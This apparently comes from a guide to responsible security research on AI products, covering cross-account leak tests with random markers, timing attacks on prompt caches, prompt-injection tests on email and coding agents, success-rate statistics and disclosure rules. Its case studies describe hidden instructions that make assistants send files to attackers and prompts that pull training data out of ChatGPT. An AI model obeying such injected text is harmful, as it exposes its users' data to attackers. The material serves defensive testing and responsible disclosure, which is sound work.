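Labels also help while the test is running. HackerOne's *Traffic Identification* describes three ways a company can recognize a researcher: by the account's email address, by the header on each request, and by the network address the traffic comes from. The company can then let known test accounts past certain defenses, turn on features for them, or see which parts of a product nobody has tested yet.

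A labelled account gives the researcher evidence of good faith that predates any findings. It also makes security staff less likely to mistake the test for an attack.

A header is weak proof of identity, because anyone can type someone else's username into it. The email alias is stronger, since only its owner receives the sign-up message. Neither one permits testing outside the program's scope. Labels can also make findings slightly less accurate. If a company exempts labelled accounts from a filter that ordinary users face, an attack might succeed only because of the label. A researcher who knows of such an exemption should mention it in the report.

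Some requests will carry no label. When an assistant opens a web page on the user's behalf, the request may come from the AI company's servers, where the researcher can't add a header. Noting the time of each such action helps the company match it to its records.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher suspects that Marlow, the imaginary assistant from the sorting exercise above, lets one user read the memories it has stored about another. Account A acts as the attacker and account B as the victim.

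1. Open both accounts with the labels the program requires. Use a separate browser profile for each, so that saved logins can't mix, and connect no outside service to both.
2. Have a password generator produce 16 random characters from the letters A to Z and the digits 0 to 9. Record this marker in a log, with the time and the account it is for.
3. In account B, ask Marlow to remember that the marker is a locker code. Then start a new chat in B and check that Marlow recalls it. If it doesn't, there is nothing for A to steal.
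4. Search A's chats, files and saved memories to confirm that the marker isn't already there. Don't type it into Marlow from account A, then or later.
5. From A, try the suspected flaw, for instance by sending a request for saved memories with B's identifier in place of A's. Use only B's identifier, never a guessed one.
6. If the marker comes back, save the request, the response and the time. Then repeat the test once with a new marker.

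If anything comes back that belongs to neither account, the researcher must stop and follow the program's rules for exposed data.

Each of the marker's 16 places can hold any of 36 characters, so there are 36¹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁴, possible markers. A model that made up a code would have one chance in that number of hitting the right one, so when the marker appears in A, the researcher can conclude that the model did not make it up.

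A plausible secret wouldn't allow that. Say B had told Marlow that its owner's dog is called Luna, and A then got Marlow to name the dog. "Luna" is a popular name for a dog, and a model pressed to answer might well guess it. Staff at OpenAI, which doesn't accept invented secrets, couldn't tell whether this one was real. The marker must also come from a generator, not from the researcher or a chatbot, because people and models both favor certain patterns.

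Models sometimes garble long random strings, but a partly correct marker is still strong evidence. The chance of guessing at least 8 of its 16 characters in the right positions is about one in 270 million.

The arithmetic rules out only coincidence. The marker could still have reached A because the researcher pasted it into the wrong window, or because both accounts were linked to the same calendar. Steps 1 and 4 deal with these cases. The researcher can also put a different marker in each place B stores data, such as memory, an uploaded file and an old chat. The one that surfaces in A then shows which store leaked.

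### A published test with two tenants

Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, used nearly the same procedure on llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models on one's own hardware. They ran the server and set up both tenants themselves. Their markers were identifiers with 122 random bits, compared with about 83 for the 16 characters above. They generated a new marker for each request, logged it, and checked beforehand that it was absent from wherever they planned to look.

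The victim tenant saved a conversation containing the marker. The attacking tenant, which had its own valid key, then asked the server to restore that conversation. The server did so in all 200 trials, because it checked that the key was valid but not that the conversation belonged to the key's owner.

Next, the researchers asked each model to continue the restored conversation and looked for the marker in its reply. The marker appeared in 126 of the 200 trials. Gemma and Qwen each repeated it in all 50 of their trials, Nemotron in 25 of 50, and Phi-4 in 1 of 50.

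The server had the same flaw every time. Someone who tested only Phi-4 and read only its output could easily have missed it, because at a success rate of one in 50, twenty attempts would produce no marker about two times in three. A model's failure to repeat the marker is therefore poor evidence that the accounts are properly separated. Researchers should also check the server's raw responses, which they can usually see in a browser's developer tools.

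### Leaks that never show the marker

A tester with two accounts can also find a leak in which no text passes from one account to the other. Many AI services use prompt caching, which saves the processing done on the opening of a prompt so that the next prompt with the same opening gets a faster answer. If all customers share one cache, someone can send a guess at another customer's prompt and learn from a fast answer that the guess was right.

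In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe testing 17 providers in September and October 2024 for caches shared between customers. One user sent a prompt made of random letters, and a second user sent another prompt with the same opening and timed the response. Two random prompts had less than one chance in 10²⁵ of sharing their first 15 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) by accident, so a stranger's prompt couldn't plausibly explain a fast response. The researchers timed 250 responses with a shared opening and 250 without, and found a clear difference at seven providers, whose caches served all customers. At least five providers made changes after the researchers told them.

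Gu and colleagues also ran into a problem that affects any test of this kind. The attacker has to send a prompt to find out whether it is in the cache, and sending it may put it there. The second measurement can then detect the prompt the attacker sent for the first. Typing B's marker into account A spoils the memory test in the same way.

### Testing agents

With an AI agent, the victim is more than an account. The agent reads mail, documents and web pages, and it can send things out, so the researcher has to own everything it might read and everywhere it might send. For an email assistant, the set-up could look like this:

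| Part | What the researcher prepares |
|---|---|
| Attacker | A separate mailbox that sends the hostile message |
| Victim | A new mailbox connected to the assistant, with invented mail and an empty address book |
| Documents | Invented files, each with its own marker |
| Web page | A page on the researcher's own server, if the assistant can browse |
| Destination | A mailbox or server, also the researcher's, where a stolen marker would arrive |

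The researcher then gives the assistant an everyday task from the victim's account, such as summarizing the morning's mail, and watches the destination. The address book needs to be empty because a hijacked assistant might write to anyone listed in it. OpenAI's Safety program also forbids tests that put any real-world account at risk, according to ITPro.

A test succeeds when the marker arrives, because an assistant may say it sent a file when it didn't, or send one without saying so. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, couldn't see inside the 63 email apps they tested, so they confirmed each hijack from its observable results. They hijacked all 63. After they informed 67 vendors, 22 acknowledged the risk, and the flaws have so far received 16 CVE numbers, which identify entries in a public catalog of vulnerabilities.

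Running the same task with a harmless message in place of the hostile one is a useful check. If the marker still arrives, the assistant is sharing too much even without an attack, which may deserve a separate report.

Several research teams have attacked commercial agents using only their own accounts. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), a study of prompt injections that stay inactive until triggered, the researchers created dedicated test accounts on live services. The only data that left those accounts was invented content they had planted, and it went to an address they controlled. They state that they accessed no real user data and no other user's account.

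The same approach works for coding agents. *GitInject* (2026) covers agents that run automatically when someone proposes a change to a software project. The researchers experimented only on repositories they created and later deleted, and they paid for the computing themselves. They still confirmed flaws serious enough to report to GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The researchers left one attack untested because it required producing material that breaks the AI providers' content rules, so that violations would accumulate against an API key. They could have used their own key, but they ruled out producing the material on ethical and legal grounds. Testing from one's own account settles whose data is at risk, but there can still be other objections to a test.

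If an agent can spend money or change bookings, tests also need stand-ins for the payments and bookings. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (2026) describes attacks in which a safety check approves one action while the agent carries out another. The other customer, the secret token and the refunded payment in its experiments were all fake.

An agent can also reveal a secret without writing it down. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, asked an agent to tidy a list that mixed genuine private records with made-up ones. The entries it refused to delete showed which records were genuine, though a search for a marker would have found nothing. On a real agent connected to live Gmail and Notion services, this method still leaked data 34.7% of the time despite an existing privacy defense.

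A researcher can test for this kind of leak by inventing both sets of records, writing down in advance which ones count as "genuine", and checking whether the agent's behavior distinguishes the two sets better than chance. With ten records in each set, random guessing would sort about half of them correctly.

### Showing that a hijack works half the time

OpenAI's requirement that a hijack work at least half the time helps engineers check whether a fix has worked. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a single success might be a fluke that engineers could never reproduce.

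The threshold is a poor measure of danger. An injection that succeeds one time in ten would still catch about 100 people if an attacker sent it to 1,000. An attacker can also send each victim several messages. If each message independently has a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one of five works is about 67%. A 50% threshold is reasonable for deciding which reports staff can handle, but a company that ignored everything below it would miss serious attacks.

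OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts a researcher should make. Suppose a hijack works in 14 trials out of 20. That is 70%, comfortably above half, but an attack with a true rate of just under half could produce the same result with some luck. A confidence interval shows how much room there is for luck. The Wilson interval, which Ibrahim and colleagues also use, suits small numbers of trials. At the 95% level, it includes every true rate *r* that satisfies

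|*p* − *r*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*)

where *p* is the observed rate and *n* is the number of trials. For 14 successes in 20, the interval runs from about 48% to 85%, so a true rate slightly below half remains possible. For 28 in 40, which is also 70%, it runs from about 55% to 82%. Only the second result excludes a rate below half.

Setting *r* to one half gives a shortcut: the whole interval lies above 50% when the observed rate exceeds 0.5 + 0.98/√*n*.

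| Trials | Fewest successes needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 20 | 15 |
| 40 | 27 |
| 100 | 60 |

OpenAI may well accept 14 successes out of 20, since it asks for a rate and not a confidence interval. The larger test of 40 attempts mainly protects the researcher. If staff try the attack ten times and it works only four times, a record of 28 successes in 40 makes it more believable that the staff's low result was bad luck.

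The figures hold only if the researcher counts honestly. It's best to fix the number of trials beforehand, because stopping as soon as the count looks good inflates the success rate. Trying many versions of the hostile message and reporting only the best one has the same effect. If ten versions each really work 40% of the time and each is tried ten times, there is about a 43% chance that at least one will succeed seven times or more. To correct for this, the researcher can pick the best version and test it again, counting only the new attempts.

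Wu and colleagues needed fewer than two attempts on average to hijack an app, but their system could write new attack text as it went. Their figure therefore measures how quickly an attacker gets in rather than how reliably an attack works, which is what OpenAI wants to know.

Each trial should also start from the same state, with a new chat, cleared memory and the mailbox's original contents restored. Otherwise the last attempt may make the assistant more likely to comply with the next one or to refuse it.

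The product can change during a test. HackerOne's *AI Security Bounty Engagement Best Practices* advises companies to freeze non-critical updates while researchers are testing, and to provide test accounts and dummy data. A company won't do this for a single researcher testing a live product, so the researcher should finish the trials within a day or so and record the model's name and the date.

### Mistakes that bring in other people

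The most obvious mistake is to use a colleague's account without permission. Even with the colleague's consent, the test would probably break OpenAI's rule that testers use only their own accounts, and a work account usually contains data that belongs to the employer and its clients. The temptation is stronger when a program requires a work or school account. Testers can avoid the problem by setting up a trial tenant with two invented employees.

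Some researchers might copy their real mailbox into the test account to make it more realistic. The messages come from other people, who never agreed to take part. If the attack works, their words end up in the researcher's logs, screenshots and report. Anthropic, for example, reserves the right to share details of a report with third parties where it needs to. A researcher can write invented mail in an hour or two and reuse it for years.

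If a shared workspace includes other people, a successful attack may reach their files. Even if the researcher controls both accounts in the workspace, the product may be designed to share information between them. When Gu and colleagues ran their audit, OpenAI and Anthropic each let users in the same organization share a prompt cache for their chat models, and documented this, so the team didn't count it as a vulnerability. To show that isolation between customers fails, a researcher needs two accounts in separate organizations.

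The easiest mistake to overlook is putting test instructions on a public web page. If a researcher testing a browsing agent hides instructions there, a stranger's agent may find and obey them, making the stranger a victim of a real attack. The best protection is to put the page behind a password that only the test agent has. If the agent can't log in, the researcher can use a long random address, ask search engines not to list the page, and take it down straight after the test. The instructions should also target something that exists only in the test account, such as the file that contains the marker, so that any other agent that reads them will find nothing to send.

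## Proving a flaw without using other people's data

A proof of concept is the smallest demonstration that shows a flaw is real. Researchers can usually produce one with two accounts of their own and some invented records, without using anyone else's data. But a test can turn up a stranger's data by accident, and some flaws, such as a database left open on the internet, expose only data that the researcher didn't create. In these cases, the researcher has to view as little of the data as possible while keeping enough evidence for engineers to fix the problem.

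### Where a proof should stop

Researchers are usually expected to show that a flaw gives them access without using that access any further. The 2025 version of Microsoft's *Penetration Testing and Security Research Rules of Engagement* gave the example of SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker slip database commands into an ordinary input such as a search box. Researchers were allowed to prove that the flaw gave them "sysadmin" access, the highest level of control over a Microsoft database server, but not to run xp_cmdshell, a feature that passes commands from the database to the operating system.

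The line between checking privileges and running system commands makes technical sense. One query can check whether the current user is a sysadmin, and it returns only yes or no, so it exposes nobody's records. Engineers know that a sysadmin can switch on xp_cmdshell, so running it would tell them almost nothing new. But it would give the researcher access to the operating system, where they could read files, break something or reach other machines.

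Microsoft's current rules no longer contain this example. They prohibit any use of a flaw "beyond initial proof of concept," including listing internal files, dumping secrets, running additional code and moving to other systems. Proving sysadmin access probably still counts as initial proof, but the rules don't state this explicitly.

The same line can be drawn for flaws in an AI product:

| Flaw | Enough to prove it | Too far |
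|---|---|---|
| One account can read another's chats | A marker saved in the researcher's own second account | Opening a stranger's chat |
| Code escapes the sandbox | Output that identifies the machine outside | Listing the files on that machine |
| A public page exposes an access key | The page's address and the place where the key appears | Logging in with the key |

Microsoft's rules support the last two rows. Microsoft encourages researchers to try to break out of shared containers, provided they stop as soon as an attempt succeeds, and forbids using other people's credentials, even ones that have already leaked publicly.

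Rewards may tempt someone who has found a way in to explore further to show that the flaw is critical. In the Copilot program, Microsoft pays $20,000 for a complete report of a critical SQL injection, $2,000 for an incomplete report, and $3,000 for a complete report of a moderate one. Microsoft reduces this temptation by letting researchers report a flaw first and send a working exploit within 90 days, for which it may pay extra. In the meantime, they can ask how far the exploit may go. Anthropic wants a working proof of concept with the report, so researchers in its program should ask before they build one that might touch real data.

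### What to do when real data appears

Suppose a researcher requests their own uploaded file and receives part of a stranger's medical letter. The companies' rules, taken together, lead to this procedure:

1. Stop. Don't reload the page, open the next record or scroll down to see what else is there.
2. Write down the time, the account used, the address requested and the steps that led there. Describe the data by kind ("a medical letter with a name and date of birth") without copying it.
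3. Report it immediately, and state plainly that the test exposed somebody's data.
4. Share the data with nobody, including colleagues and the person it belongs to.
5. Delete every copy.

A researcher can violate the fourth step by accident when using AI tools. Pasting the response into a chatbot for help with the report sends the letter to another company. If an AI agent was running the test, its model may have received the data before the researcher saw it. The report should mention any such disclosure, because the company receiving the report may need to ask the model's maker to delete the data too.

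Deleting data also takes more work than closing a window, because copies can remain in the browser's cache, a proxy's log, backups, and screenshots that a phone or laptop uploads automatically. A researcher can make deletion much easier by using a separate browser profile and turning off automatic uploads before the test.

Admitting an accident is usually safer than hiding it. Microsoft promises not to sue, press for prosecution or notify the police over accidental or good-faith violations of its bounty terms. Microsoft alone decides whether a violation was accidental or in good faith, and it says that researchers who contact the company before doing anything doubtful improve their case significantly.

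### How the data clauses differ

All the companies want the researcher to stop and tell them, but they disagree about what should happen to the data afterwards. The table also includes the Department of Justice's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy (VDP)*, which covers research on the department's own websites and has a different rule on deletion.

| | When to stop | What to tell | What to do with the data |
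|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | When a flaw exposes other people's data | Submit a report immediately | Delete all copies |
| Anthropic | At the minimum needed to reasonably prove the flaw | Include any inadvertent access in the report | Don't download or retain any |
| Microsoft | Immediately on accidental access | Notify Microsoft, then acknowledge the access in the report | Delete it and don't share it |
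| Department of Justice | Once the flaw is established or sensitive data appears | Notify the department immediately | Arrange its destruction once the flaw is fixed |

OpenAI's clause puts the report before the deletion, which implies that copies of the data may exist for a while. A researcher can therefore reasonably keep the data while writing the report and delete it straight afterwards.

Anthropic's clause allows no such interval. Researchers cannot obey it literally, because a browser has already downloaded whatever it displays. The sensible reading is that they must not save anything on purpose and must delete whatever the software saved automatically. Anthropic also doesn't separately tell researchers to stop, but its ban on exploiting a flaw further than necessary has the same effect in most cases.

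The Justice Department's approach helps engineers most, since they can ask for the example again if they can't reproduce the flaw. It also leaves someone's private data on a researcher's laptop until the flaw is fixed, which could take months. Prompt deletion is probably the better rule for an AI company, because the company already holds the original data and often a record of the request. But if its logs don't include the server's response, the researcher may have deleted the only evidence. A researcher worried about this can describe the response in the report and ask whether the company needs anything else.

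### Keeping enough evidence for a fix

Engineers mostly need to know how to reproduce the flaw. The exact request, time, account and product version are usually more useful to them than the contents of a stranger's file. A tester can show how serious the exposure is without identifying anyone by listing the names of the returned fields, such as "email" and "date_of_birth".

If the response included an internal record number, the researcher should give it to the company. It means little to outsiders, but the company can use it to find the affected person. The researcher doesn't need to include the person's name or email address, because staff can look those up.

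A screenshot can help if the researcher redacts it properly:

- Cover the private text with a solid block of color. Software can sometimes recover text that somebody has only blurred or pixelated.
- Save the result as a flat image, because a black box drawn over a PDF may leave the words underneath.
- Leave the field labels and the time visible.
- Delete the original, including any copy in the recycle bin.

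Some researchers replace private data with a hash, a fixed-length code calculated from the text, so that the company can confirm a match without receiving the data. This is unsafe for short, predictable items such as phone numbers. There are only ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, so anyone with an ordinary graphics card can hash them all within minutes and find the match.

Anthropic's 2025 disclosure policy listed screen recordings among the evidence a report might contain. The researcher should make the recording after they understand the flaw, and it should show the flaw working between two test accounts. Recording the original search could capture a stranger's data before the researcher has time to hide it.

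Showing how many people a flaw affects is harder. Sometimes the product reveals the number, for instance through a label like "1 of 48,000" or record numbers that go up by one for each new customer. A database can usually count the rows in a table without displaying them, but that takes another query after the researcher has proved the flaw, which rules like Microsoft's may not allow. The company can count its own records, so the researcher can report that the number is unknown and explain why it might be large.

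### When a model prints somebody's details

A conventional server that returns a stranger's record must have had the record. A chatbot can print a convincing name, address and phone number that no system ever held. Such details can have three origins:

- The model invented them, as it might invent a character in a story.
- The model memorized them from its training data, perhaps from a web page that is still public.
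- The product leaked them from another user's chat, file or memory.

A leak between users is an urgent security flaw, while an invented answer usually earns no bounty. Memorized personal details fall between the two because they may already be public, but the person they describe never agreed to have a chatbot share them.

#### Why checking is a problem

Searching the web for personal details that appear in a model's output can show whether they are real, but if they are, the researcher has used a stranger's data and sent it to a search company. Calling a phone number from the output is worse, and it proves little, because a number the model made up can belong to somebody by chance. Repeating the question can help distinguish memorized details from invented ones, because a memorized address tends to come back while an invented one often changes between answers. This is also risky, because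 if the data came from another user, the researcher has deliberately accessed it twice.

Leaving the text unchecked is also risky, because Anthropic tells researchers to validate every flaw and may close theoretical reports written by AI or produced by scanners. The requirement to validate therefore conflicts with the ban on using other people's data whenever the only evidence is a stranger's details.

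The company is much better placed to check, because it can search its training data, its users' stored files and the conversation record without showing the details to anyone new. One objection is that a company would rather find that its model made something up than that it leaked data. An outsider can't easily verify the company's answer, but can ask which of these sources staff searched, which makes it harder for the company to dismiss the report without looking.

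#### A procedure for uncertain output

1. Send nothing more in that chat. Asking "who is this?" may draw out further details.
2. Search the test data and markers on your own computer for the text. A match means that the test worked and no stranger is involved.
3. If the details plainly belong to a business or public office, such as a bank's customer service line, make a note and carry on.
4. Look at the response that has already arrived, without requesting it again. If the text is in a field meant for files, memories or tool results, the application probably fetched it from somewhere, so report a suspected leak to the security program.
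5. If it appears only in the model's answer, report it as "origin unknown". Mention any clue, such as a reference to events after the model's training ended, which would make memorization unlikely.
6. Give the time, the model's name, the prompt and the conversation identifier. (In Copilot, typing "/id" displays it.)
7. Delete local copies, and ask the company what to do about the chat itself.
8. Wait for an answer before running the same test again. A different test is fine if it can return only your own data.

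In the seventh step, the researcher asks the company whether to delete the chat stored in their account, because it is also a copy of the data. Deleting it might destroy the record staff need, while keeping it could breach the rule against retaining data, and the company can settle this with a one-sentence answer.

Researchers who follow this procedure will send some reports about people who don't exist. That is acceptable because the procedure can catch a leak early, as long as each researcher sends one report about the behavior and not one for each name. Microsoft can suspend people who submit many incomplete or unvalidated reports.

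### The open DeepSeek database

In January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek was suddenly famous for its low-cost AI models, the cloud security company Wiz examined how well DeepSeek protected its systems. Wiz's researchers mapped about 30 DeepSeek web addresses reachable from the internet and found two unusual open ports, the numbered channels through which a server accepts connections. The ports led to a database that required no password.

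Anyone could run commands on the database from a page in a browser. Wiz's researchers listed its tables and found one, called log_stream, with more than a million log entries dating from January 6, including chat histories and access keys in plain text. Wiz warned that an attacker might also have been able to copy files from the server, depending on its settings, but said that it ran no intrusive queries "beyond enumeration", or listing what was there.

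According to Futurism, Wiz's staff sent emails and LinkedIn messages to every DeepSeek account they could find or guess, and nobody replied. DeepSeek still took the database down "in less than an hour," Wiz's technology chief, Ami Luttwak, said in Reuters' *Sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to web, cyber firm says*. Luttwak added that the database was so easy to find that Wiz was probably not the first to find it.

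Wiz doesn't mention an invitation from DeepSeek, so its research would have broken a bounty program's scope rule before anyone opened the database. Wiz did better on the data rule, because a list of table names shows that strangers can query the database and doesn't reveal anyone's conversations. But the columns had uninformative names such as "string.values" and "_source", so Wiz could hardly have known that they held chats and keys without reading at least a few entries. OpenAI's clause would have required the researchers to stop at the first entry. The Justice Department's 2017 framework offers a looser option, which is to let researchers view only what they need to identify the flaw. A quick look at a few lines would probably meet that standard.

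A stricter approach would not have delayed the repair, because any engineer told that a company database was publicly accessible without a password would want to close it immediately. The researchers could also still have obtained the number of entries without viewing any rows. But the public would not have learned the most important fact, that the logs contained people's conversations. Only DeepSeek could have disclosed that, and it did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment.

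### The McHire hiring chatbot

Most McDonald's franchisees in the United States hire through McHire, a website where applicants chat with Olivia, a bot made by Paradox.ai. In June 2025, two security researchers spent a few hours reviewing McHire after seeing complaints about the bot's nonsensical answers (Carroll and Curry, 2025, *Would you like an IDOR with that?*).

They applied for a job at their local McDonald's and tried a prompt injection on Olivia, without success. Then they noticed a login link for Paradox staff and entered "123456" as both username and password, which gave them administrator access to a test restaurant. All the employees listed there worked for Paradox, so this access didn't yet show that anyone's data was at risk.

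Next they applied for a job at the test restaurant and viewed the application from the employer's side. The site fetched the application using a number, about 64,185,742. When they tried a lower number, they received another applicant's name and contact details. The response also included a token, a kind of temporary key, that would let someone log in as that applicant and read the raw chat.

Carroll and Curry began reporting the flaw once they realized its potential impact, but Paradox published no security contact, so they emailed people at random. Their timeline is unusually exact:

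| Time (US Eastern) | Event | Time since the report |
|---|---|---|
| June 30, 5:46 p.m. | They report to Paradox.ai and McDonald's | |
| June 30, 6:24 p.m. | McDonald's confirms receipt and asks for details | 38 minutes |
| June 30, 7:31 p.m. | The password no longer works | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| July 1, 10:18 p.m. | Paradox.ai confirms that it has fixed the problems | 28 hours 32 minutes |

Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the weak password exposed 64 million records. Paradox reported in its *Responsible Security Update* (2025) that five candidates' information was viewed. The figures are consistent because the 64 million includes records that were accessible but that nobody opened.

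Under typical AI bounty rules, Carroll and Curry's first violation was logging in to an account that wasn't theirs. Microsoft's ban on using other people's credentials has no exception for weak passwords. Paradox's later cooperation doesn't change this, because a company can't authorize access after the fact, as the *Sullivan* case showed. They then passed the stopping point in OpenAI's clause by continuing beyond the first stranger's record. A few more records make it less likely that the first was a fluke, but Paradox could have tested that itself.

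The researchers might have been able to prove the flaw without opening a stranger's record. They had already applied for a job at a real McDonald's, so they could have tried to open that application from the test restaurant's account. If it had opened, that would have shown that the permission check had failed, and they would have seen only their own personal data. They would have needed the application's number, which the applicant's side of the site may not have shown.

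The researchers would have missed very little by strictly following the rule against using real user data. Before they opened anyone else's application, the number on their own suggested that the system held around 64 million records. But if they had followed the own-accounts rule and not tried the password, they would have stayed on the applicant's side of the site, where they had found nothing, and left the flaw for someone else to discover. A company can solve this by giving researchers a test employer account, which Paradox already had.

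### Training data from ChatGPT

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) recovered hundreds of passages that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on text from the public internet, had memorized word for word. Each passage had appeared in only one training document, so a detail was not necessarily safe because it appeared on only one page. They found that larger models were more vulnerable.

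OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to behave as a helpful assistant, and it appeared to reveal almost none of its training data to older extraction methods. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found a kind of prompt that made it abandon this behavior and produce raw text. With $200 worth of queries, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data, including personal details of dozens of people.

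#### How they knew that the text was real

The researchers didn't have ChatGPT's training data, so they assembled nine terabytes of public web text and searched it for each output. They counted a match only if at least 50 tokens in a row were identical. In a check on newly published news articles, they had found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that to be safe.

The researchers then examined 15,000 outputs for personal information and found memorized personal details in 16.9% of them. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal details, 85.8% actually did. A tester therefore can't safely assume that the model made such details up. The figures come from one attack on one model in 2023, so they don't measure how often ordinary chatbot answers contain a real person's details.

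The remaining outputs, about one in seven, were not necessarily invented either, because an output can lack a match simply because the collection was too small. When the team searched Google by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 online, while their own collection contained only 70.

Searching a local copy is better for privacy than typing strangers' details into a search engine, because the details stay on the researcher's machines. But few independent researchers can store and index nine terabytes of text, which is another reason to leave the check to the company.

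#### Where a strict rule would have stopped them

In a companion blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the team says they noticed the odd behavior on July 11, 2023, while working on something else. They didn't understand it until July 31, when a search matched long outputs to a public dataset. They sent OpenAI a draft on August 30 and published on November 28, after the standard 90 days. They give no date for a fix.

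They also doubted that OpenAI could fully fix the problem by blocking their prompt. The prompt was one way to exploit the underlying flaw, which was that the model had memorized its training data. A filter could easily stop that prompt, but another exploit might bring out the same text.

The study clearly breaks the data rule when judged by OpenAI's July 2024 wording. The team should have stopped the test when the first real email signature appeared. It collected thousands of passages, kept them and searched them for personal information. The team was careful in other ways, notifying OpenAI and delaying publication, but the rule has no exception for careful research.

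A strict reading would have hidden the most in this case. One email signature might have been a coincidence or an isolated mistake. The team needed thousands of outputs to show that ChatGPT released training data about 150 times as often under their attack as in normal use, and to estimate that a well-funded attacker could extract around a gigabyte. Nasr and colleagues mention that several other people came across the same strange behavior in early August 2023 without realizing that the text was training data. Those people had no large-scale check to identify it.

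The team could have measured much of this while exposing less personal data, because the outputs also included poems, program code and copies of software licenses. Software could have discarded anything that looked like a phone number or an address before a person read it, then counted matches in the rest. That would have shown how often the model repeated its training data, but not how much of the repeated text was personal. OpenAI could have measured how much was personal by running the prompt and comparing the results with the actual training set. This would have been more accurate, but the public would have had to rely on OpenAI's account.

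Researchers who want to repeat such work need permission first. Microsoft lists training data extraction as an example of prohibited access. OpenAI's 2024 text is more open. It offers possible rewards, in very limited cases, for academic research on training data disclosure, and gives an address for submitting papers. It doesn't say that such research may ignore the data rule.

#### Later work

*Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, 2024) found that testing a model with a single method underestimates the danger. Slightly changing the prompt, or using a smaller or earlier version of the model, revealed different passages of training data. Combining the results let an attacker extract up to twice as much. Removing duplicate passages from the training data, a common defense, did not prevent this increase.

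Attacks like those of 2023 work less well on some newer models. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) cites a test of Gemini 1.5 Pro in which the model abandoned its normal behavior in 44% of 3,750 attempts, but only 0.35% of the resulting text was copied from training data. The researchers judged this extraction method too expensive because it rarely succeeds and its output is hard to verify.

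They ran their own test much as the minimum-proof rule would require. Once they got Gemini 2.5 Flash to show the behavior that had preceded leaks in earlier models, they stopped without trying to extract training data. This put no stranger's details at risk, but it left open whether the newer model would have leaked any.

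## Reporting a finding and making it public

A researcher who has proved a flaw on test accounts still has to convince the company's staff that it is real. Staff can usually reproduce a flaw in ordinary software by repeating the researcher's steps. With an AI model, the same steps may not trigger the flaw again, so staff need enough detail to tell a rare failure from a false alarm. The researcher then has to find out when the company allows publication, and companies differ more on this than on how to test.

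### What a usable report contains

GitHub asks for a short summary, steps to reproduce the flaw with evidence such as screenshots or server requests, and a statement of what an attacker can achieve. It treats a report as incomplete if the researcher writes that a flaw "could lead to" harm but doesn't demonstrate it.

An AI flaw needs more than that. Suppose hidden text in an email makes Marlow, the imaginary assistant, send a file to an attacker. A report might include:

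| Detail | Example | Why staff need it |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | The exact email, the task given to Marlow and the settings switched on | Changing one word can change the model's answer |
| Model and version | The name shown in the app, and any special mode | Closely related models can behave differently |
| Access route | Website, phone app or API, and the country | The same model may have other instructions or filters elsewhere |
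| Date and time | December 3, 2026, 14:05 to 16:40 UTC | The company may have changed the model since |
| Conversation identifiers | One for each trial | Staff can look up what happened |
| Success rate | 28 of 40 trials, each in a new chat | Staff know how many attempts to make |
| Impact | The file reached the attacker's mailbox, and Marlow never asked for confirmation | Staff can judge how urgent the repair is |
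| Data touched | Invented records in two test accounts | The company can tell whether it has a privacy breach to investigate |
| Publication plans | Nothing published yet | A public flaw needs a faster response |

Google's staff couldn't always reproduce a problem, even from a well-written report with a clear video, according to Brown and Jaycox. Google may tune a model differently in different products or retune it later, so a fault can disappear and come back. When an attempt fails, staff can't tell whether they made a mistake, the researcher did, or the fault appears only about once in a hundred tries.

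The reported success rate helps staff decide how many times to try an attack before they doubt the report. If an attack works once in a hundred attempts, staff who try it 20 times have an 18% chance of seeing it, and they would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance. If it works half the time, they have a 97% chance of seeing it within five attempts. Five failures are therefore strong evidence against a claimed rate of 50% but almost none against a claimed rate of 1%.

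A conversation identifier is useful even when the attack never works again, because staff can use it to look up what the model did the first time. Not every company keeps a full record, so the researcher should also save the raw response if it contains only their own data.

Staff can't learn much from the model's name alone. "Claude" could mean any of several models, with or without extended thinking, used on Anthropic's website, through its API or inside another company's product such as Cursor. Developers told Longpre and colleagues in the FLARE-AI survey of reporting systems that they need the model, version, access route and location, but most forms only have a field for the name. Users often can't see the exact version of an online service, so the date may be the only clue to it.

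In the survey of 12 systems, only CERT/CC and Google ask reporters whether they have published the flaw or are about to. Researchers using other forms should volunteer this information.

#### Impact depends on the company

One company may accept a demonstration that another would reject. GitHub generally doesn't count a prompt injection as a security flaw if the user chose to give the AI tool the untrusted content, but the same injection might qualify for OpenAI's Safety program. A report to GitHub should therefore show that the attack bypasses a security control without requiring the user to trust anything malicious.

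#### One flaw, one report

Anthropic wants one vulnerability per report, unless the researcher has to combine several to show the impact. It pays once for vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause, so ten wordings of one prompt injection belong in one report. When two people report the same flaw, the first gets the reward only if staff can fully reproduce the flaw from that person's report. A researcher who sends a vague report first could therefore lose the reward to someone who sends a complete one later.

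A complete report can still be short, because the log of all 40 trials can go in an attachment. GitHub complains of multi-page theoretical narratives that make the finding hard to locate.

Some evidence should never go in a report. If an image model produces sexual images of children, possessing or sending them may be a crime, even as proof. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems give guidance on this. Their own form begins with a question about such material and, if the answer is yes, directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the report.

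### When a researcher may publish

| Program | What the researcher needs before publishing | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security program (July 2024 text) | Authorization from its security team | OpenAI aims to give it within 90 days of receiving the report |
| Anthropic, public bounty | Written confirmation | None stated |
| Google, as Brown and Jaycox described its terms in 2024 | Reasonable notice to Google, with time for a fix | No fixed number of days |
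| Anthropic, jailbreak program | Express permission, under a non-disclosure agreement | None, and the duty continues after a fix |

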